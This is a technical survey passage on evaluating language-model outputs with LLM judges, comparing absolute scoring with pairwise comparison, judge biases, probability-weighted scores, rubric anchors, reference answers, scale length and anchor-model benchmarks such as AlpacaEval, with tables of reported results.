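Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call this failure distracted evaluation. Let p be the criterion that the judge has to apply, y an answer to the prompt x, and y_f a rewritten version that is equally good by p but has some irrelevant feature f. The judge is distracted if its evaluation R changes anyway:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

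Tripathi and colleagues tested three such features: an assertive tone, long and dense wording, and flattering politeness. They instructed a language model to rewrite answers with these features but leave all facts and figures unchanged, including wrong ones. The judges were four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen. In comparisons, each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In absolute scoring, each judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

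The first experiment used MT-Bench. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer and asked the judge again. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted that as a flip. The table gives the percentage of flips for each judge and feature.

| Judge | Assertive, scoring | Assertive, comparison | Wordy, scoring | Wordy, comparison | Flattering, scoring | Flattering, comparison |
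|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped under comparison and 9% under scoring. The three features distracted the judges about equally, and larger judges were not reliably harder to distract. In comparisons, the large Llama flipped more often than the small one, while the large Qwen flipped less often than the small one.

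These figures count changed verdicts, which are not necessarily errors. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and a more confident or courteous answer may sometimes be better. The experiment also had no neutral paraphrase as a control, so some of the changes may come from rewording alone.

To remove the doubt about quality, Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 400 prompts, each containing a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check. One prompt combines a question about how to pay taxes with instructions to write exactly three paragraphs, include certain keywords, and use bullet points in one of the paragraphs. The judges were told to assess only the formatting and ignore length. Both answers in each pair followed all three instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Under absolute scoring, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93%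 of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs and tended to choose the assertive, wordy or flattering version.

The contrast in ties is weaker evidence than it looks. Probability-weighted averages for two differently worded answers would almost never be identical, so these ties must come from whole or rounded scores, and rounding hides small preferences. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have tied on all the pairs without being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

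Some independent evidence suggests that comparison produces winners even when the answers are close in quality. Yagubyan's two judges gave paired answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners when they compared the answers. Questions with almost equal scores often had high flip rates across repeated runs. If the comparisons had detected a real difference that rounding had hidden, the winner should have been more stable.

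The most telling experiment tested whether tone could outweigh a real fault. One answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or all of them. With plain wording, both methods identified the better answer, most reliably when the other broke several instructions. Tripathi and colleagues then made the faulty answer more assertive. Comparison became much less accurate when that answer broke one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. Rounding cannot explain this difference, because a slight preference for confidence can break a tie but should not outweigh a missed instruction. Tone probably had more influence when the judge compared the answers directly. Absolute scores did respond to real faults, so general insensitivity does not explain their resistance to tone.

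A leaderboard test gave more mixed results. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models once from comparisons and once from scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. In the comparison ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca 13B and LLaMA 13B climbed considerably, which suggests that a developer could gain places by changing a model's tone. The score ranking moved less, but it wrongly placed GPT-4, the most capable of the six, in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 13B.

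All four judges date from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because GPT models had written or edited the test answers, had a strong position bias and did not provide the probabilities the study needed. A stronger judge may be distracted mainly in close comparisons, as o3 was in Remeli and Hardt's experiment with needless repetition.

### The Comparative Trap

In an earlier study, *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in comparison, but also cases in which comparison was clearly better. They explain both with the example of a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two research engineers may favour the more fluent speaker, even though the other has stronger technical skills. If both speak equally well, seeing them together helps the interviewer decide who suits the job. They also cite psychological experiments from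 the 1970s in which people simplified difficult choices by attending to only a few features.

They tested this on two sets of pairs with human verdicts. The ordinary set had 1,131 verdicts on opening answers from MT-Bench. The adversarial set, from LLMBar, had 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. One LLMBar prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its path. The misleading one lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and other uses. GPT-3.5 compared the two and chose the list for its breadth, although the prompt asked for a single example.

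The table shows how often four judges agreed with the human verdict, in per cent. Jeong and colleagues designed the hybrid to combine scoring and comparison.

| Judge | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparison | LLMBar, hybrid | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparison | MT-Bench, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
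| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

For every judge, comparison did better than scoring each output alone on MT-Bench and worse on LLMBar. GPT-3.5's 36% on LLMBar is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to prefer the misleading answers. Stronger judges were much less vulnerable. GPT-4o did only two percentage points worse with comparison, a difference of six of the 319 pairs. Because these models all date from 2023 and 2024, the results are better evidence of how the error arises than of how often current judges make it.

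The contrast between the two datasets also comes partly from how Jeong and colleagues read the scores. Human raters could declare ties on MT-Bench, so the researchers used the whole number that the judge wrote. LLMBar has no ties, and there they used a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. Two equal whole numbers count as a tie, which is wrong whenever the human rater preferred one of the answers. This put scoring at a disadvantage on MT-Bench that it did not have on LLMBar.

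Jeong and colleagues tested whether this handicap explained the whole difference by using weighted scores on 358 pairs of chat answers from RewardBench. Comparison still did better. GPT-4o reached 93.9% with comparison and 90.2% with separate scoring, while GPT-3.5 reached 88.0% and 75.7%. GPT-4o's gap was less than 4 points, though, compared with 17 on MT-Bench. The pairs were different, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the weighted scores, but rounding probably accounts for a good part of the MT-Bench result.

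The human raters on MT-Bench also voted on answers side by side, and the same features may have influenced them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors that read only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. GPT-4o's 69.4% is barely higher, although ties may have been counted differently in the two figures. The voters were not necessarily wrong, since careful writers tend to organise their answers well and surface form often goes along with quality. But a judge can evidently do well on MT-Bench without assessing much of the substance.

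To find out why comparison failed on LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chosen it anyway. Asking for an explanation also lowered the accuracy of all four judges in the table, with GPT-4o-mini's falling from 68% to 63%.

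In their hybrid, PrePair, the judge first analyzes each answer in its own call, without seeing the other. In a further call, it reads both answers with the two analyses and names the better one. In the example about artificial intelligence, the separate analysis of the long list noted that the prompt had asked for one example, and GPT-3.5 then chose the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

A control experiment suggests that most of the gain came from analysing each answer in isolation. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% on LLMBar with the full hybrid, but 37.6% when it wrote analyses in the same format with both answers in view. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way, so a judge that misleading answers seldom affect gains little from the method. On MT-Bench, the hybrid lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each but did not lower those of the other two judges.

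The hybrid needs one extra call per output, but a developer can reuse each analysis. Twenty outputs for the same prompt need only 20 analyses, even if the judge compares all 190 pairs.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

The most common objection to absolute scoring is that the scores are too coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same response. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with frequent ties.

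Defenders of scoring reply that much of the missing detail exists inside the judge, in the probabilities that it assigns to the possible scores. Developers usually throw this detail away by reading only the likeliest score, whereas a weighted average like the one in G-Eval, which Liusie and colleagues tested, keeps more of it. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to two answers:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest score | Mean score |
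|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 8 | 8.35 |
| Answer B | 40% | 55% | 5% | 8 | 7.65 |

The most likely score is 8 for both outputs, so they tie on that measure. The mean score is 0.05 × 7 + 0.55 × 8 + 0.40 × 9 = 8.35 for A and 7.65 for B, so A wins. The developer keeps the same judge, prompt and scale, and needs no additional calls.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested such averages most systematically, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters score answers from 1 to 9, then checked which answer in each pair scored higher. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which human raters were unanimous. A judge got one point for scoring the correct answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent when the judge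 wrote a score without an explanation.

| Judge | RewardBench, likeliest score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, likeliest score | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

For the two judges whose ties Wang and colleagues analysed, nearly all of the gain on RewardBench from using the mean score instead of the likeliest one came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. Llama's likeliest scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of those, so the expected gain was 6.7 points and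 the actual gain was 7.1. GPT-4o's likeliest scores still tied on 20% of the pairs when it could choose from 99 values, so a finer scale was no substitute for using the mean.

Averaging the scores does not necessarily bring back the influence of irrelevant features. Tripathi and colleagues also used probability-weighted scores when they found flip rates of about 9% for absolute scoring.

Comparison still helped some judges after scoring improved. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it named the better of two answers, 2.5 points more than with mean scores. The small judges often did better with mean scores. Llama, for example, reached 79.3% on RewardBench by scoring and at most 76.8% with both answers in one prompt. On MT-Bench, however, Llama and Mistral did better with both answers in one prompt, though sometimes only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts takes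 a more capable judge, and that small judges should score each text by itself.

In Liusie and colleagues' results, the advantage of comparison over scoring for the smaller Llama 2 mostly disappeared with G-Eval's weighted averages, so the results contradict this advice less than they first appear to. Much of the apparent weakness of scoring in small judges therefore comes from using only the single score the judge outputs, rather than averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

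The method works best if the judge gives its score without first writing an explanation. When GPT-4o explained first, the standard deviation of its possible scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a model argues for a score, it puts nearly all the probability on that score, so the mean provides little information beyond the most likely score. Explaining first lowered Llama's accuracy with the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

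Some providers also do not disclose the probabilities, so Jeong and colleagues could not compute weighted scores for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. A developer can approximate the mean by running the same scoring prompt several times and averaging the results, but the extra runs reduce the saving that makes absolute scoring attractive.

The quality of the scoring prompt also matters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that with a generic rubric for single answers, no number of test items could make the results reliable enough. Replacing the rubric with MT-Bench's own scoring prompt raised the upper limit on reliability from 0.623 to 0.798. Comparison avoided that limit but introduced position bias, which favoured the first answer by 8.6 percentage points on average. Without balancing the order, this bias would be 1.23 times the typical difference that the evaluation was meant to detect.

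### Direct assessment in machine translation

Machine translation researchers switched between scoring and comparison more than once before LLM judges existed. In 2006, the first year of their annual competition, WMT, human raters scored translations on five-point scales. From 2007, raters ranked up to five translations of the same sentence instead. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters agreed better with each other, and with their own earlier verdicts, when they ranked. The organisers tried a new form of scoring, called direct assessment, in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017.

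In direct assessment, a rater sees one machine translation beside a human reference translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how adequately the machine translation expresses the reference's meaning. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) reports that the organisers adjusted for strict and lenient raters by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation. If a strict rater averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and a lenient one averages 70 with a standard deviation of 15, a 50 from the first and an 85 from the second each become 1.

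Single scores were still noisy, so the organisers collected 15 ratings for each sentence that needed its own score, which made the averages almost completely repeatable. They could not get enough ratings for five language pairs, so they turned those scores back into comparisons and kept only pairs of translations more than 25 points apart.

One reason for abandoning ranking was that translations suffered unfairly if raters often saw them next to very good ones, as Bojar and colleagues note. A formula such as the Bradley–Terry model can allow for strong opponents, but it cannot undo the effect of this contrast on raters' judgements. Thurstone had expected that effect to be slight for complex material.

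LLM judges show a related effect. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one with a different answer. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the replaced answer came first or last.

The other reasons for the switch were practical. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) attributes it to the number of pairs that ranking requires. In *Direct Assessment*, a presentation of the WMT trial, Graham (2016) estimated that ranking took about eight hours of raters' time per system and direct assessment about two and a half. Crowd workers could also do all the rating for translations into English, because with a reference translation they didn't need to know the original language.

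In the trial, the two methods' results had correlations between 0.920 and 0.997 for seven language pairs. WMT switched largely because scoring gave almost the same ranking for less work. The correlations are based on averages of many ratings per system, so they do not show that a single score is as reliable as a single comparison.

Scores can also help when a ranking is not enough. By 2021, Microsoft was using direct assessment to decide whether a translation system was ready for release.

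As translation systems improved, direct assessment began to fail. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that it wrongly rated high-quality human translations below machine output. WMT responded in 2021 with a more detailed method, MQM, in which raters mark every error and classify its type and severity, and a formula converts the errors into a score. In a simpler successor, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors without classifying their type, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT. Both methods make raters look for specific errors but still produce a score for each translation.

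Side-by-side display has since returned. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents a version of ESA in which the rater sees several translations at once. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on software for collecting such ratings, cites the official report on the 2026 competition, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

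## Fixing the points of a scale with descriptions, reference answers and graded examples

An instruction to score an output "from 1 to 5" leaves the judge to decide what each number means. Two judges can agree that an answer is mediocre, yet one gives it a 2 and the other a 3. Some researchers therefore fix the points of the scale with descriptions, reference answers or graded examples. A score, unlike a comparison, can mean something by itself, and they hope to keep that advantage without relying on the judge's own idea of quality.

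Personnel psychologists faced the same problem when supervisors rated staff on scales marked with words such as "good" and "excellent", which supervisors interpreted differently. Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, replaced the words with examples of observable behaviour, an approach now known as the behaviourally anchored rating scale. One group of head nurses wrote examples of how a good, average or poor nurse might behave. Another group then sorted the examples by the quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall kept only the examples that most nurses sorted the same way and placed at about the same point on the scale.

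Prompts for LLM judges use three similar devices: written descriptions of the levels, a reference answer and graded examples. Suppose a judge has to grade explanations of why the Moon has phases. A bare prompt might read:

> Rate the explanation below for accuracy and completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. Reply with the number only.

An anchored prompt for the same task might read:

> Rate the explanation below from 1 to 5.
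>
> 5: Says that the Sun lights half of the Moon and that we see a changing share of that half as the Moon orbits the Earth.
> 4: Gives this explanation with a minor error, such as the wrong length of the cycle.
> 3: Mentions sunlight or the orbit but does not explain the changing shape.
> 2: Describes the phases without giving a cause.
> 1: Gives a wrong cause.
>
> Reference answer (score 5): "The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon travels round the Earth, we see more or less of the lit half."
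>
> Example (score 1): "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon."
> Example (score 3): "The Moon goes round the Earth and reflects the Sun's light."

With the bare prompt, a judge might give a fluent answer about the Earth's shadow a 3 for effort. The level descriptions rule that out. The reference answer helps when the judge cannot produce the correct explanation or would give the shadow explanation itself. The graded examples make the descriptions less open to interpretation, since a lenient judge might otherwise accept any mention of sunlight and an orbit as a full explanation.

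### Descriptions of the levels

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of an anchored prompt to see how much each contributes. They used BiGGen Bench, whose varied tasks each come with handwritten criteria, descriptions of all five score levels and a reference answer that merits a score of 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each response five times. The table shows how closely the average scores correlated with human scores.

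| The prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

GPT-4o lost 0.179 when both parts were removed, more than the combined 0.103 it lost when each was removed alone. Each part evidently makes up for some of what is lost when the other is missing. Llama, the weaker judge, lost more in every case.

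The anchors made little difference to how consistently GPT-4o scored the same response. Across five scores, alpha was 0.908 with both anchors and 0.896 with neither. The scores without anchors were consistent, but they measured something other than what the human raters had scored.

Anchors also made written explanations unnecessary. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was about the same whether it gave only a score (0.664) or explained itself first (0.666). Without anchors, skipping the explanation lowered the correlation from 0.487 to 0.422. Anchors therefore suit probability-weighted scoring, which works best without an explanation.

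The criteria in this experiment include both a statement of what to look for and the level descriptions, so the losses cannot be attributed to the descriptions alone. When Yamauchi and colleagues kept the descriptions of only levels 1 and 5, scoring worked at least as well as with all five. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, still describes every score so that readers know what each one means, though it cites research suggesting that simpler instructions may match human ratings better.

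Newer judges gain less from detailed prompts when the task is simple. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity. They compared a minimal prompt with a long one that described every level and included examples and scoring principles. On a seven-point scale, the long prompt reduced the average distance from the human score from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment. The minimal sentiment prompt already defined 1 as very negative, 4 as neutral and 7 as very positive, and the judges apparently needed little more. Human raters also agreed with each other less about toxicity (an alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), so there was more for a definition to clarify.

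Detailed instructions can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. In a second task, the same ten models marked answers as correct or incorrect. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. With the long prompt, which told them to reject an answer for a single critical error, the share was 52.4%, but accuracy stayed about the same.

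A clearer description may still fail to match what human raters had in mind. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split existing rubrics into small clauses, found those on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with each other rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, did little to raise agreement among the judges but left them slightly closer to the experts, though that difference could be due to chance. On medical conversations and dialogue, the procedure did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

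*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers a likely reason. Judges came closest to human raters when a level description referred to something visible in the text. They fell short when its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on other texts they had seen. For example, an essay's cohesion may be "good" by the standards of people learning English, and a judge that takes the word literally will score it too low. Smith and Kendall's nurses had less of this problem because people in their own profession chose and tested the examples.

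### Reference answers

A description such as "gives the correct cause" does not help a judge that cannot identify the correct cause. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined this problem with 1,200 answers from six models. Forty of the questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, and 160 were new ones on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus.

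Five of the models then served as judges, grading the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with a correct one written by people. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts for answers graded one at a time. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Correct, no reference | Correct, own | Correct, human | Incorrect, no reference | Incorrect, own | Incorrect, human |
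|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges graded at close to chance level on questions they had got wrong. Using their own answers as references helped little or not at all, whereas a human reference helped a lot. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups of questions, so GPT-4o's 0.81 does not show that it graded better on questions it could not answer. A judge that can answer most of the questions itself can have a good overall kappa and still grade poorly on the rest.

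Comparing answers did not solve this problem either. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. A kappa of 0.30 here means it chose correctly about 65% of the time. This is compatible with Remeli and Hardt's finding that judges can rank models on questions they cannot answer, because a 65% success rate can produce a good ranking after thousands of comparisons. But that rate is too low to decide whether a particular answer is right.

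The quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. With human references, the small Qwen model agreed better with the analysts than GPT-4o did with its own references. However, the analysts worked from the same human references, which favours judges that saw them too. Krumdick and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers as references after people had confirmed that they were correct, and much of the gap between human and machine references disappeared. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the references being correct, so people can check a model's answers instead of writing new ones.

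Reference answers need to be checked. GPT-4 wrote the references in MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3. Deliberately wrong references made judges reject many correct answers, although a judge occasionally detected the mistake and did not follow the reference. Reference answers to unrelated questions did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. Using a judge's own answer as the reference is also risky, because it makes the judge more likely to accept its own mistakes.

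Judges from 2026 usually grade answers correctly, even on very hard questions, when they are given a correct reference answer. For the correctness task described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, along with the verified answers. The judges were right about 96.5% of the time. This figure is probably somewhat too high because, for 553 of the questions, the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth and so could not detect errors that most of the judges shared. On the other 47, two judges given the same prompt disagreed 36.5% of the time on average.

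For open-ended questions, a reference answer can serve as a list of points to cover. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge scored answers from 0 to 5 by how many of an expert's teaching points they contained. On 100 answers, its scores agreed with a human expert's at a weighted kappa of 0.655. The judge was not tested without a reference, so the result does not show how much the reference contributed. The method is better suited to grading teaching answers than to grading a travel blog post about Hawaii, which can be excellent without resembling any particular reference.

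### Graded examples

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested graded examples on school essays. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each aspect of an essay in a separate call, both with the original rubric and with a version that added background information and three graded essays of low, medium and high quality. The table shows Kendall's tau between the model and human scores for an argumentative essay task.

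| Quality | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, with examples | Llama, original | Llama, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The same additions helped GPT-4o on all five qualities but didn't help Llama on any of them. They mostly brought GPT-4o up to Llama's level without the additions. On two other essay tasks, the changes were generally smaller, and Llama gained slightly on some qualities.

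More examples were not always better. The rubrics for overall quality came with 10 to 18 graded essays. Cutting the number to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative task but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. The argumentative examples came with explanations of their scores and those for the other task did not, so the explanations may have been more useful than the scores.

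Examples also have to resemble what the judge is grading. The example essays answered the same question as the essays under test. In another experiment, the judges answered yes/no questions about whether a response followed its instructions, and the examples came from different instructions. Adding these examples raised tau only from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and lowered it from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. Graded papers were also poor anchors for judging submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Developers may therefore need a new set of examples for every question to get reliable ones, which is expensive.

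Examples can mislead when they cover only part of the scale. If the Moon prompt contained only answers worth 4 and 5, a judge might treat the weaker one as the bottom of the scale and have no lower score left for the answer about the Earth's shadow. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by including a low, a medium and a high example, but good examples of the extremes can be hard to find. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had no sentence with an average human score of 7, which would have required every rater to give the maximum, so they accepted an average of 6.7. They also preferred sentences on which the raters agreed. Such clear cases illustrate a level but don't show where the boundary with the next level lies.

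### The length of the scale

A scale with more levels can express smaller differences, but each level is harder to define. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human and average judge scores, overall and for each of the six benchmarks, which supplied 25 items each.

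| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

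The 0–5 scale had the best overall result and came first on four benchmarks, but it led 0–100 by only 0.013 overall. Agreement does not fall steadily as the scale gets longer, so the study is better evidence against 0–10 than for short scales in general, although 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. The choice of scale also matters less than the type of task. Pooling very different items raises the intraclass correlation, which is 0.853 overall but below 0.6 for summaries, misconceptions and chat answers.

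Scores from different scales are not interchangeable either. A judge that gives a chat answer 3 out of 5 will not necessarily give it 60 out of 100. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and measured their consistency across the three scales. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.949 on ToxiGen but 0.740 on MT-Bench.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales gave smaller errors. The average error was 0.51 points with whole numbers from 1 to 7, 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 100. Rounding probably explains part of this. The human scores were averages of 10 or 15 ratings, and when that average is 4.4, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers is off by 0.4 points. Li and colleagues avoided this rounding error by allowing fractions, so the two studies do not really conflict.

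Some criteria support only two levels. When the Salamandra team tried to write five descriptions for each criterion, even experts had trouble telling the levels apart for some criteria, so the team switched those criteria to pass or fail. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, found that dropping the middle grade of three raised agreement between judges and people from roughly 0.55 to 0.73 in macro F1, which gives each grade equal weight. Much of this gain is automatic, because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common grades and 0.50 with two.

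### The pull of numbers and positions

A list of level descriptions can introduce a position bias even when the judge sees only one output. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares choosing a level from such a list to answering a multiple-choice question. All six judges it tested favoured certain positions in the list, though the positions varied by model. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also mattered. To measure the bias, the study rotated the levels so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Averaging a judge's scores over such rotations should also cancel much of the bias, but it requires extra calls.

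The numbers on a scale can influence a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes earlier work that estimated which numbers a model favours by having it generate random numbers, then used the result to correct the probabilities of its scores. The score printed beside a reference answer, usually a 5, could have a similar influence. Developers can check for this using the method in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which replaces the reference worth a 5 with references worth 1 to 4. If the judge applies the scale correctly, it should give the same response the same score whichever reference it sees.

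Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured a pull of this kind on their toxicity task, where one scale ran from −3 for harmless to 3 for very toxic. A harmless sentence should get a −3, but zero usually means neutral. On this scale, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 on the other scales. The long prompt largely corrected the problem. Excluding this scale from the average reduced the bias from 0.21 to 0.14 with the minimal prompt, but only from 0.12 to 0.11 with the long prompt.

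## Comparing every model with one anchor model

Level descriptions, reference answers and graded examples help a judge that scores outputs one at a time. Benchmarks that compare outputs often use another kind of anchor, a single model whose answers are compared with those of every other model. They do this mainly to reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing 22 models with each other takes 231 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing one of them with the other 21 takes only 21.

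An anchor saves more comparisons as the leaderboard grows. Adding a 23rd model takes 22 more comparisons per prompt if every pair of models is compared, but only one with an anchor. The scores are also easy to interpret, since a model that wins half of its comparisons is about as good as the anchor in the judge's view. Adding a model doesn't change the win rates of the models already listed.

The drawback is that the benchmark doesn't compare most pairs of models directly. If A beats the anchor more often than B does, A ranks above B. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, but *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences sometimes aren't.

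### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts that resemble what people asked Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford University. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model under test and the anchor both answer every prompt. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers to each prompt in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and the leaderboard ranks models by it. The anchor always scores 50%. A model whose probabilities on four prompts were 90%, 60%, 30% and 20% would also have a win rate of 50%.

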